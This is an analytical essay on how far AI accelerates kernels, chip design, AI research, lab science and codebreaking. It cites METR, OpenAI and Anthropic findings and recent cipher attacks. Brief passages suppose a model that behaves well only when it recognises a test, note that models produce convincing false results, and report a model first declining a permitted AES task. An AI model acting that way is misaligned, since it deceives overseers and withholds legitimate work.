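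Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that cheaper and better AI brings in more customers, whose payments fund more research and computing power. This loop could continue after the kernels have reached their limits, but only if people keep buying. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a similar loop between competing economies and finds that an early lead can either fade or compound, depending on the assumptions.

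### Why a percentage is worth more to a larger owner

A search for a better kernel costs about the same whether the result will run on a thousand chips or a million. Suppose a search costs $1 million and cuts computing costs by 1%. OpenAI, with a 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion, would save about $500 million a year. A company that spends $10 million a year on computing would save $100,000 a year and take ten years to recover the cost of the search, by which time it would have replaced the chips. The Meta team likewise reports that small kernel improvements save millions of dollars in its advertising systems.

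A large owner can therefore pursue many small savings that would cost a smaller owner more than they saved. Twenty separate savings of 1% would let the same machines do about 22% more work. But a single 1% saving barely changes the gap between two large companies. If OpenAI had 10% more computing power than a rival and only OpenAI found the saving, its lead would grow to about 11%.

Smaller users also get some improvements without paying for the search. Nvidia distributes its kernel library to its customers, Alibaba has released its specialised agent publicly, and Google is offering AlphaEvolve to businesses. An owner that wants an advantage from a better kernel has to keep it private.

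### Designing chips

Chip design combines steps that software can score in minutes with decisions whose results may take years to appear.

| Step | Available score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to build | Simulated performance on expected workloads | Which AI models people will use when the chip arrives |
| Writing the circuit description | Tests and formal proofs | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
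| Simplifying the circuit | Proof that the old and new versions give the same outputs | Whether the original was correct |
| Arranging the parts | Wire length, crowding and estimated area | Problems that appear once the wiring is complete |
| Checking timing and power | Detailed calculations from the finished layout | Differences between the model and the manufactured chip |
| Manufacturing and testing | Measurements of real chips | Failures that take months of use to appear |

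Checking logical equivalence (the third row) is the closest to mathematics, since a program can often prove that two circuits behave identically for every input. Choosing what to build is the furthest from it, because a design team has to guess what AI models will look like two or three years later. If the team guesses wrong, the chip can be very efficient but poorly suited to the models it has to run.

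Even the design steps that can be scored have produced long disputes. In 2021 a team at Google led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human designers. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method as closely as they could and reported in 2023 that an older search technique, simulated annealing, usually did better. The Google researchers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* re-examined the paper and did not retract it, and Google says it has used the method, now called AlphaChip, in designing several generations of its TPUs.

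The dispute lasted partly because the AI system learned from quick estimates of wire length and crowding, which were only a stand-in for the chip's real speed and power use. Those become clear only after much more design work. Google also could not release its confidential TPU designs, so outsiders had to test the method on other chips.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which runs trained models for users, is a more recent case. OpenAI said in June 2026 that the design had taken nine months from its first version to tape-out, the point at which a design goes to the factory, and that its own AI models had sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts who tested the chip at OpenAI's invitation, count about 16 months from hiring the first team members. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time to design such a chip from scratch at one and a half to two years, so Jalapeño was quick by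 either count. But OpenAI's partner Broadcom reuses circuits from its earlier chips, according to the same article, which saves time without AI. In the comparison that Friar reports, Jalapeño produced more text per unit of power than the commercial systems. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the quick design or to the chip's quality.

### Waiting for factories and data centres

A finished design still has to become a working chip. According to Shan and colleagues, work on Jalapeño began in mid-2024 and reached tape-out about 16 months later, in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI was testing the chip in June 2026 and planned to start using it for customers later that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). On that schedule, the whole project would take about 28 months, including about 12 after the design was finished. By Amdahl's law, halving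 the design time would make the project 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI could design the chip instantly, the project would still take about a year, making it only 2.3 times as fast.

To benefit from a better chip design, an actor needs a factory with room to make it, and new capacity can take years to add. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A factory needs clean rooms, specialised machines and trained staff, which a better circuit layout doesn't provide. Good design is even less able to make up for missing capacity in a country that export controls have cut off from the most advanced chip-making machines.

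Data centres are faster to build. In 2024 xAI, the predecessor of SpaceXAI, installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines for power. A large data centre on an empty site usually takes one to three years, and connecting it to the electricity grid can take longer. AI can help plan the work and lay out the cooling, but builders still have to wait for concrete to set and transformers to be delivered.

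Software improvements can avoid some of this wait because they run on machines that already exist. Roughly half of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 served its users. Applying the 20% cost saving to that half would add as much capacity as about 200,000 H100s, or two data centres the size of the original one in Memphis.

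## Speeding up research in AI and in the laboratory sciences

Faster kernels make an existing AI design run more efficiently, while research can produce a better design. Epoch AI reports that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, as algorithms and data improve. These figures depend on doubtful statistical assumptions, and relaxing those assumptions can change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Even so, a several-fold gain each year is much larger than the 20% that OpenAI saved through its kernel work. If AI can speed up this research, an actor with a lot of computing power may gain far more from it than from making its existing systems more efficient.

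### Which steps of AI research have a cheap checker

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, would let models learn with less computation. The project has five steps.

| Step | How to check it | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Having the idea | Try it | The rest of the project |
| Writing the code | Compare its output with that of a slow, trusted version | Minutes |
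| Running the experiment | Measure how well the trained model predicts new text | Little for the measurement, but someone has to train the model first |
| Interpreting the result | Repeat the experiment with other settings and larger models | Many more experiments |
| Choosing what to do next | See whether the choice pays off | Months of staff time and compute |

Only the code can be checked both easily and fairly completely. Small experiments are the next easiest to check. METR (2026) describes the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By April 2026, AI agents had been credited with four recent contributions. Work at this scale can matter for large models too, since the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, adopted Muon, an optimiser from the contest. But METR warns that some of the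 relevant ideas may have been in the agents' training data.

In the Redwood Research essay on easily checked software, Greenblatt counts only a few parts of AI research as easily checked, including writing fast code for a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools, and trying out prompts against a cheap benchmark. Greenblatt is unsure about collecting data and about building the environments in which models practise, because a flawed environment can look fine. Tuning a full-scale training run doesn't qualify. Its speed is easy to measure, but each test needs an expensive run, and some changes that save time also affect what the model learns.

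### How much fast engineering adds

By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 60% of the work instant, research as a whole becomes at most 2.5 times as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 95% it is twenty. Small differences in the share of work left to people therefore change the forecast greatly.

In April 2026 Greenblatt expected only a moderate speed-up from easily checked engineering alone, after which AI companies would quickly run into another bottleneck. Most of their research needs either expensive tests or research taste, which is judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth the resources. Greenblatt thought AI systems were improving much more slowly in taste than in their general ability to carry out tasks. To use expensive experiments more efficiently than the best human researchers, an AI would need taste at least as good as theirs, which Greenblatt thought was at least several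 years away.

The limit of 2.5 assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of projects. Suppose a typical project takes three days of coding and two days of other work. If coding becomes instant, a researcher can finish 2.5 such projects in the time that one used to take. The researcher can also take up a project that nobody would have attempted before because it needed a hundred days of coding and two days of thought. Research gains more than the formula allows if such projects are especially valuable, and less if researchers were right to skip them.

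Some evidence suggests that the mix of coding and other work has changed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that staff once passed over some experiments because writing the code would have taken a day or two, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half of their time, and every project still needed the same proportions of coding and other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code.

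METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher produces. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the inference. One person replied to Kwa's note that they could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

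Doing more research can make up for some lack of taste. Greenblatt believes that much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would still speed up progress a great deal. In a deliberately extreme example, Greenblatt imagines AI that does every easily checked task at a trillionth of what it costs people to do it, but is otherwise no better than the models of early 2026. AI research would then probably accelerate enormously by some unfamiliar route, such as running vast numbers of tiny experiments.

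### The software intelligence explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) examines what might happen once AI does all the research into AI software. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software again. Progress could therefore accelerate without new chips, although each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

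The outcome depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let m be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m). The AI workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

If m is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. If m is 1, every doubling takes a year. If m is one half, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

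This calculation treats research as labour alone, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a fixed stock of chips, ten times as much labour gives about 3.5 times as much progress, and a hundred times as much labour gives less than 13 times. In the doubling calculation, m would have to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. More efficient software reduces the compute that some experiments need, which would lower that threshold.

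Some improvements also need large training runs to be worth much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If developers estimate their progress over a period when their training runs were growing, they will count some gains that a fixed stock of chips could not have produced. Davidson accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

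Greenblatt and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel debated the role of taste on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*). Greenblatt argued that AI research is in some ways easier to train on than mathematics. When a model tries to halve the time needed to reach a certain accuracy, its progress can be measured along the way, whereas mathematicians often can't tell how close they are to a proof. Improvements in AI also tend to add up without interfering with one another.

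Patel replied that some of the most valuable ideas don't come from optimizing a metric. One example is scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and compute. They helped developers train much better models, but an AI rewarded for winning a small training contest would have little reason to look for them. Greenblatt thought that such ideas are shallow compared with the deep ideas of mathematics, and that AI systems mainly lack practical intuition about experiments. They could already match mediocre researchers, but such researchers don't help much.

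The median forecast was for four or five years' worth of progress in a single year once AI matches the best human researchers, which Greenblatt expected around 2030 or 2031. Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic trained its Mythos model with about a thousand times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Repeating that jump in one year on the same chips would require better software to make up the whole difference. Patel pointed out that many researchers were already trying to make models reason in 2022, but that this worked only once far more compute was available. Greenblatt agreed that plentiful compute compensates for mistakes in an experiment's design, but thought that much more skilled labour would have helped too.

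### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and conducting about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not test those models.

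The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

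Drawing on other evidence as well, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for the conclusion.

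A twofold speed-up would exceed Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Lorica notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

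The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR was fairly confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

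If AI did cause most of a doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the increase. Better models come from more training compute as well as better software, so software research would have to go two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

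In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. By Amdahl's law, even a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90% of the researchers' former work. That would probably include much work that can't be checked easily, unless the researchers had also changed what they worked on.

Tadepalli offers an explanation that attributes less of the acceleration to AI. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and counting that compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The calculation assumes that Anthropic did so. If it did, the acceleration is weaker evidence of AI's skill at research and stronger evidence of the value of owning a lot of compute.

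Another explanation is that Anthropic benefited late from a change OpenAI had already made. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), asks why both changes shouldn't have the same cause. The timing fits a separate analysis by Epoch AI, which found that reasoning models as a group had improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's data on newer internal models make a one-time jump less likely but don't rule out this explanation, because reasoning training seems to have raised OpenAI's pace permanently.

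### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes loss as a common measure of progress and gives the company's own figures.

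OpenAI reports loss as "log-perplexity", the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next piece. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

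Loss is a checkable target because scoring a finished model is quick and the result is hard to dispute. Training the model is the expensive part. Developers can test thousands of ideas on small models, but they have to judge which ones will still work in a large, expensive training run.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

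The newer line covers less than a year, and human research might explain it. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then around March 2026 finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary improvements accumulated unused while OpenAI acquired more chips, then all appeared within a few months. Nothing OpenAI has published rules this out. If it is right, the fast decline should slow once the accumulated improvements run out.

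OpenAI's measurement used only a small set of text from its own code and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, although the blog post calls this unlikely.

Loss also does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve but stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *At fixed perplexity, open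 weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that among reasoning models with public weights, ability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the best models' overall trend.

### Two forecasts

In November 2026 Patel gave up much of the scepticism of the earlier debate. Patel had expected shortages of compute and data from human experts to hold back AI research, and earlier in the year would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason.

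Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, forecast a longer timeline later that month in a debate hosted by Patel. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil had argued that AI progress needs more compute and data as well as more research effort, and that models still lacked abilities that benchmarks capture poorly, such as common sense.

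The comparison with mathematics supports Patel for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics. Full-scale training runs are different because each failure is far more expensive than checking a failed proof by computer, and a thousand failures would ruin any company. Patel's forecast therefore depends on small experiments reliably predicting the results of large ones, or on AI learning to choose its large experiments well. Even Erdil's 20% is a substantial probability for an event that could happen within about two years.

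### Waiting for the laboratory

The same problem is harder to solve in the laboratory sciences, because scientists usually need cells, chemicals, animals or patients to check an idea. *AI in Science*, a September 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues, covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

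These are the scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. But the growing backlogs are what we would expect if AI speeds up reading, writing and analysis more than it speeds up experiments. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards testing and checking. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a month gains little from thirty new ones unless it can tell which ten are best.

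AI can help most by selecting better designs to test. If 1% of designs work, a laboratory has to test about 100 to find one that does. If AI raises the share to 10%, about ten tests are enough, so the same laboratory finds ten times as many working designs without running any experiment faster.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had helped design proteins that showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs bound their targets. If each design independently had an 11% chance of binding, testing 20 would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds.

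A protein that binds its target is still a long way from being a medicine. Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how long the remaining steps can take. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to choosing a drug candidate, finishing in early 2021. It gave the drug to the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

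On that timetable the whole process will take about ten years, and instant design would have saved about a year and a half. Doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether their lungs get worse, and more compute can't shorten the wait. AI could help more by choosing better drug candidates. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so doubling that rate would double the number of new medicines from the same number of trials, although each drug would take as long as before.

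### Whether safety research gains less

Research on making AI safe may gain less from AI than research on making it more capable. A lower loss counts as progress in capability without further argument, but a safety researcher may need to show that a model will behave well in untested situations, including ones in which it could benefit from deceiving its users. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the test and still be dangerous.

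Some safety problems can be scored numerically. The think tank IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open safety problem. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The difference is large, but this was a problem where the score showed which hypotheses had worked.

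Greenblatt has had more mixed results with small, practical safety projects. The AI agents completed fairly straightforward work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their main weakness was poor judgement, since they made bad choices and mistook weak work for good work. Greenblatt often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of work of little value. In April 2026 Greenblatt expected that AI would soon often manage many weeks' worth of well-specified safety research.

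Many safety experiments use existing models and so need no large training run. Where compute is the main bottleneck, safety research might therefore speed up more than capability research. Its disadvantage is that progress is harder to check, which would matter most under an agreement like the one Pachocki proposes. As Kaplan describes it, developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They could measure the loss to two decimal places, but they would have to judge whether they understood the models.

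## Breaking ciphers and finding software flaws

Codebreaking and finding software flaws require only computers, whereas laboratory scientists have to wait for cells and patients. A government may be able to use a success the same day. Results are also easy to check, since a key is correct if it turns a captured message into readable text, and an input that crashes a program has exposed a flaw in it. Of the checkable fields, these two bear most directly on state power, because governments, armies and banks protect their secrets with encryption and run much of the same software as everyone else.

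Quick checks help attackers more than defenders. An attacker can confirm that an attack works by recovering a single key, but a defender needs a mathematical proof to be equally sure that a system is secure, because years of failed attacks show only that nobody has broken it yet.

Ciphers also make good training material. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) points out that developers can weaken a cipher by different amounts to give a model a series of problems, each slightly harder than the last.

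### HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on two ciphers by Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a recipient confirm who sent a message. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency.

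HAWK relies on the difficulty of finding the rotation that turns one lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, into another. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked on the problem together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, another worked out how to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

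For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. At the same speed, an attack that takes three hours with 2^38 operations would have taken about 23,000 years with 2^64. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and the attack doesn't work on other lattice schemes. No working system used HAWK. Doubling the key size would restore its security, but the small keys and signatures were much of its appeal. Saarinen (2026) reports in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the next day.

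The other target was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, meaning one in which the sender and recipient share a secret key. AES scrambles a message by repeating the same operation in rounds. The version that Mythos Preview attacked has 10 rounds, but researchers often study versions with fewer to gauge the full cipher's margin of safety. The best attacks on 7 rounds had to try 256 possible values at one stage. Mythos Preview found a calculation that gives the same result for all 256, so the attack no longer had to try them. Together with some other changes, this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

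The faster attack still needs about 2^89 operations. The attacker must also get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under the secret key, which would take about 1.3 million years at a billion billion messages a second. The full 10-round cipher is unaffected.

Anthropic also gave early results for LEA, a cipher for small devices.

| Cipher | Version attacked | Best earlier attack | New attack | What the attack does not break |
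|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Smallest key size | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations | Larger key sizes |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 200–800 times slower | About 2^89 operations | The full cipher |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 operations | Under an hour on a desktop computer | The full cipher |

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers the HAWK attack much more important than the one on AES. He writes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack used well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

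The AES work required more human encouragement than human expertise. The model at first declined to try, on the grounds that nobody could find anything new in such a heavily studied cipher. Over three days, an Anthropic researcher sent it three substantive messages, telling it to look for harder ideas and not to switch to an easier cipher. So a person still decided which problem was worth the effort.

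### Checking the attacks

Mythos Preview took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Nobody can run an attack that needs 2^89 operations, so they had to check the reasoning. They weren't cryptographers, who might have been quicker. The attacks on HAWK and LEA were much easier to check, because anyone can choose a random key, run the program and see whether it recovers the key.

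Green expects human checking to slow progress, since models are even better at producing convincing false results than real ones. The delay matters less to a spy agency than to a university, because the attacks an agency most wants are ones it can run, and those are the easiest to check.

AI can also help with the checking. In June 2026 four researchers published what they believed was a far faster attack on HAWK, based on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen used AI models to implement it, which took two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version, and in none of 51 trials on a version twice the size. One of the assumptions turned out to be wrong. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, later told other cryptographers that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis".

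### The attack on McEliece

McEliece, which dates from 1978, is the oldest public-key encryption scheme that cryptographers still consider safe from quantum computers. The public key is a disguised error-correcting code. The sender encodes a message with it and deliberately adds errors that only someone who knows the code's hidden structure can remove efficiently.

*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, published in August 2026, describes a method for telling a McEliece public key from a random table of zeros and ones. Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, who wrote the paper, credited AI with helping on the proof, according to AI Frontiers. The method takes a quasipolynomial number of steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of the key's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, if n is 1,000, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10^30, while 2^n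 is about 10^301. The method applies to every version of the scheme that NIST considered, though it isn't yet practical for any of them.

Recognising a key does not by itself let an attacker read a message, and Saarinen notes that the scheme's security proofs never assumed that its keys look random. Ghoshal and colleagues also outline a way to decrypt messages, but it depends on unproved conjectures, and they could not test it from start to finish. As of mid-August, Saarinen had found no strong evidence either that it works on the standard versions or that it fails. *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026), a later paper, estimates how much computation it would take to recover a key of each standard size if the attack can correctly identify enough of the hidden values. McEliece is therefore weaker than cryptographers thought, but nobody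 has shown that it is broken.

Some attacks need very little computing power. With AI's help, Saarinen extended another recent method and recovered the keys for five puzzles from a McEliece contest that closed in 2024. Three took three to six minutes each on a laptop. The organisers had rated those three at 240 to 252 on a scale based on brute-force search. The hardest puzzle anyone had solved by the deadline was rated 83. The method works only on keys with particular settings, so it doesn't threaten the standard versions of McEliece.

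The necessary models aren't confined to a few companies either. CryptanalysisBench, a collection of 191 codebreaking tasks, includes ciphers for which nobody had published a practical attack. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, quotes results in which five models each broke at least six of these ciphers at full strength. Anyone can download the parameters of one of the five, GLM-5.2.

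An actor with a lot of compute can still search much more widely. A thousand searches at the same cost as the one on HAWK would total $100 million, or 0.2% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Such an actor may also have a better model than anyone else for a few months, which probably matters more. AI Frontiers estimates that only a few hundred researchers work on a typical branch of post-quantum cryptography, which means that many ciphers have had little expert attention.

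### Whether public-key encryption is possible

Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper sees everything they send. For example, a website publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a secret that only the website can decrypt. The two sides then use that secret as the key for a faster symmetric cipher. Nobody has proved that any public-key scheme is secure, and a clever enough mathematician might break all of them.

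In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which problems are hard. AI Frontiers uses them to examine how much of cryptography could remain secure against AI that is superhuman at mathematics.

| World | Which problems are hard | What cryptography is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | None whose answers are easy to check | Almost none |
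| Heuristica | Some, but hard cases are rare and difficult to find | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Many, but nobody can create a hard problem while knowing its answer | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Symmetric ciphers and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Some of these functions also have a secret shortcut for reversing them | Public-key encryption as well |

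Most cryptographers think we live in one of the last two worlds. Functions that are hard to reverse seem easy to find, since almost any function that mixes its input thoroughly will do. Designers of symmetric ciphers can therefore make them harder to reverse by adding more mixing whenever an attack comes too close to breaking one.

The problem behind a public-key scheme has to be hard for everyone except the owner of the secret, which requires much more mathematical structure than a symmetric cipher needs. People have found only a handful of suitable structures, and an attacker may be able to exploit the features that make them useful. For example, in 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. An AI that is superhuman at mathematics would therefore probably threaten public-key encryption well before symmetric ciphers.

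If we live in Minicrypt, people could still sign software updates and encrypt their own files. Two people could exchange keys in person, but strangers would need a trusted intermediary to give them a shared key, much as a SIM card carries a secret that a phone shares with its network. The intermediary could read their messages, and a government could order it to do so. AI Frontiers suggests dividing the job among five providers in different countries, so that at least three would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key. Without such a safeguard, the end of public-key encryption would give governments much more power over their own citizens, even if none gained an advantage over a foreign rival.

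### Stored messages and slow replacement

A new cipher protects only the messages people send with it, not older messages that adversaries have copied. According to Tsai, the NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already storing encrypted traffic to read later.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple inequality for testing whether a cipher will be replaced in time. Suppose messages must stay secret for s years, replacing the cipher will take m years, and someone will be able to break it b years from now. If s + m is greater than b, some messages will become readable too soon. A ministry that needs ten years of secrecy and fifteen years to change its systems is already late if anyone will be able to break its cipher within 25 years. If it could change its systems in one year, it would be late only if the break came within 11 years.

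Stored messages matter less for signatures than for encryption, because a forged signature can let an attacker install a malicious update but doesn't reveal past messages. Engineers have therefore usually replaced encryption before signatures.

New algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use, according to NIST, as cited by AI Frontiers. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old algorithm, including in products bought from other companies. Both ends of a connection have to support the replacement before either can stop accepting the old one. Some equipment has its cipher fixed in the hardware. The NSA has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

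Switching to new encryption is much faster where a few companies control both ends of the connection. Browser makers can update most of their users automatically, whereas a water company may have to send an engineer to every pump. NIST published ML-KEM, its main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, in 2024. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), by December 2026 it protected about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the web.

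The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December have made the timetable more urgent. The companies will not publish their methods and have not said which ciphers are affected (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the government's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These curves are among the most common forms of public-key cryptography, and the best known attack on them should take about 2^128 operations. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about one of these curves, P-256, but says that no public paper shows how much weaker it is.

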